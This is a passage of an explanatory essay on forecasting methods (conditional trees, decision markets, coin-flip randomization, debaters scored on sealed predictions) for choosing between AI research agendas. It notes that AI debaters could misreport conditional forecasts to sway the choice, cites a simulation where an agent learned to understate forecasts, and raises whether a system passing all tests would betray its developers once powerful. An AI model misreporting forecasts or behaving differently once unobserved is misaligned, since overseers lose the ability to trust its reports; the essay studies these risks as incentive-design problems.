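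Much of the disagreement came from broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct. The groups were much closer on a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, and a laboratory can't get that answer sooner by running an experiment.

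### Finding better cruxes with conditional trees

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions about the same kind of risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would change this estimate considerably. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, either on its own or given an earlier event, so the questions form a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria.

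They ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how far each answer would move a forecast and how likely that answer is. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25 percent and thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The average change is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points.

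If the event had only a 1 percent chance of happening but would still lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, the average change would be about 0.4 points.

Eight superforecasters rated the questions. The table compares some of the best questions with popular ones from forecasting platforms, on a scale where 100 percent is the value of knowing the final outcome.

| Question | Source | Value of information |
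|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, will AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or work? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How much revenue will deep learning bring in? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI's superalignment project succeed? | Platform | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a particular version of the Turing test? | Platform | 0.27% |

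Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is encouraging, but there were only eight raters, and even the best question had a low value. The two most informative questions in the table are also about disasters, and a laboratory needs to choose its research before those disasters happen.

The method took a lot of work, but McCaslin and colleagues think language models could reduce it. Two AI debaters could propose hundreds of possible cruxes for A and B, and the director would need to consider only those that might change the decision.

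### Decision markets and void bets

A director could also base the decision on the forecasts alone. In a decision market, another of Robin Hanson's proposals, traders bet on how well each option would turn out if chosen, and the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. Bets on the other options are void, because nobody will see how those would have turned out.

Voiding bets on the agenda that isn't funded gives traders a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a manager hiring one of two developers, and the same numbers work for agendas. Suppose the market gives A a 60 percent chance of producing a usable result on time and B an 80 percent chance, while a trader believes the correct figures are 70 and 80 percent. If the trader honestly raises A's forecast to 70, the laboratory still funds B, and the trader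 earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's forecast below 70, the laboratory funds A, the worse agenda. The accurate bet on A then makes money on average, and the false bet on B costs nothing because it is void.

An AI debater rewarded for accurate conditional forecasts would have the same incentive. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this in a market if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues extended the result, proving that strict incentives for honesty require every option to have some chance of being chosen. They also showed how to provide such incentives, by dividing a trader's usual score for the chosen option by the probability that the decision-maker would choose it.

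Suppose the laboratory funds the agenda with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. Scores for the less likely agenda are multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets its 5 percent chance of being chosen. The trader expects the same profit from improving either forecast and gains nothing by influencing the choice.

This honesty depends on sometimes choosing the worse agenda. If the agendas are worth 12 and 10 points, choosing the worse one 5 percent of the time loses 0.1 points on average. Lowering its chance to 1 percent would reduce that loss but require multiplying the scores by 100, so the laboratory would risk much larger payments. It would also have to fund the worse-looking agenda whenever the lottery picked it, and a director might be tempted to draw again.

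Sealed forecasts may avoid the need for a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) argues that under certain conditions, forecasters who report simultaneously have a reason to be honest because they are unsure enough about what the decision will be. This approach might fail if debaters can guess what the director will choose.

It is also uncertain whether AI systems would learn to exploit a market without a lottery. In simulations of a single learning agent, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found that the agent usually learned to report much as it would in a market with a lottery, but in some runs it learned to understate some of its forecasts.

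### When a good forecast doesn't show cause and effect

Even honest conditional forecasts can mislead a decision-maker. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels are less likely to die, partly because they tend to be richer and healthier in other ways, so a good forecaster would expect them to live longer even if vitamin D did nothing.

Something similar could happen with research agendas. Suppose a laboratory's research succeeds 80 percent of the time in years when it has plenty of computing power and 40 percent of the time in lean years, whichever agenda it funds. The two kinds of year are equally common, but the laboratory funds agenda B in 80 percent of the good years and 20 percent of the lean ones. If traders didn't know which kind of year was coming, an accurate market would forecast a 72 percent chance of success if the laboratory funds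 B and 48 percent if it funds A. The director would conclude that B is much better, although the choice makes no difference.

Random choice solves this problem too. The laboratory could announce that a coin flip will decide one in ten of its funding choices, and that only bets on those choices will count. The supply of computing power doesn't affect the coin, so the forecasts would have to reflect what each agenda contributes. Traders also couldn't profit by influencing the other nine choices. But a laboratory that makes ten such choices a year would get only one usable result a year.

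### Scoring debaters on registered predictions

A laboratory could combine these methods in one procedure:

1. The director writes down a preferred agenda and what would change the decision.
2. The debaters propose tests and submit sealed forecasts of the results, along with what each result would imply for the agendas.
3. An arbiter checks that the forecasts are consistent. The director picks a test only if its results could change the decision often enough to justify the cost.
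4. The arbiter registers the test's success threshold, the planned analysis and the decision that will follow each result. People who work on neither agenda run the test.
5. Each debater's reward is its own forecasting score minus its opponent's.
6. A coin decides a small share of the laboratory's funding choices, and only those count when the laboratory scores forecasts of how the agendas would turn out.

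The reward in the fifth step is zero-sum, but it still favours honest forecasts because a debater can't change its opponent's sealed forecast. In the test of B's theory, B's debater gives the theory a 75 percent chance of passing and its opponent gives it 50 percent. Under the Brier score, B's debater gains 0.19 if the theory passes and loses 0.31 if it fails. Neither debater gains from a test on which their forecasts match, so both have a reason to look for real disagreements. The director picks the test because the debaters have no reason to prefer disagreements that matter.

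Researchers have tried several parts of this procedure separately. Scientists have registered opposing predictions and had neutral teams test them, and Mellers and colleagues used AI to help design experiments. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports a benefit from arguing with a language model in experiments with 807 adults. None of these studies rewarded AI debaters for registered predictions or used the results to choose a research agenda. The coin flips are the least tested part, since the case for them here rests on proofs and simulations.

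A good score on near-term tests may also be weak evidence of good long-term judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it gave little indication of which views to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend. A laboratory should compare its debaters with such rules as well as with each other.

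### Questions with no near-term crux

For some strategic questions, no test could change the decision in time. One is whether a system that passes every test its developers can safely run would betray them once it had real power. Another is how to weigh a modest improvement now against a chance of a large one later.

The procedure can at least show when a pilot isn't worth paying for. This is the case if the debaters make the same forecast for every affordable test, or if no result would change the director's choice. The director should then decide without a pilot, or split the money if both agendas can make good use of half.
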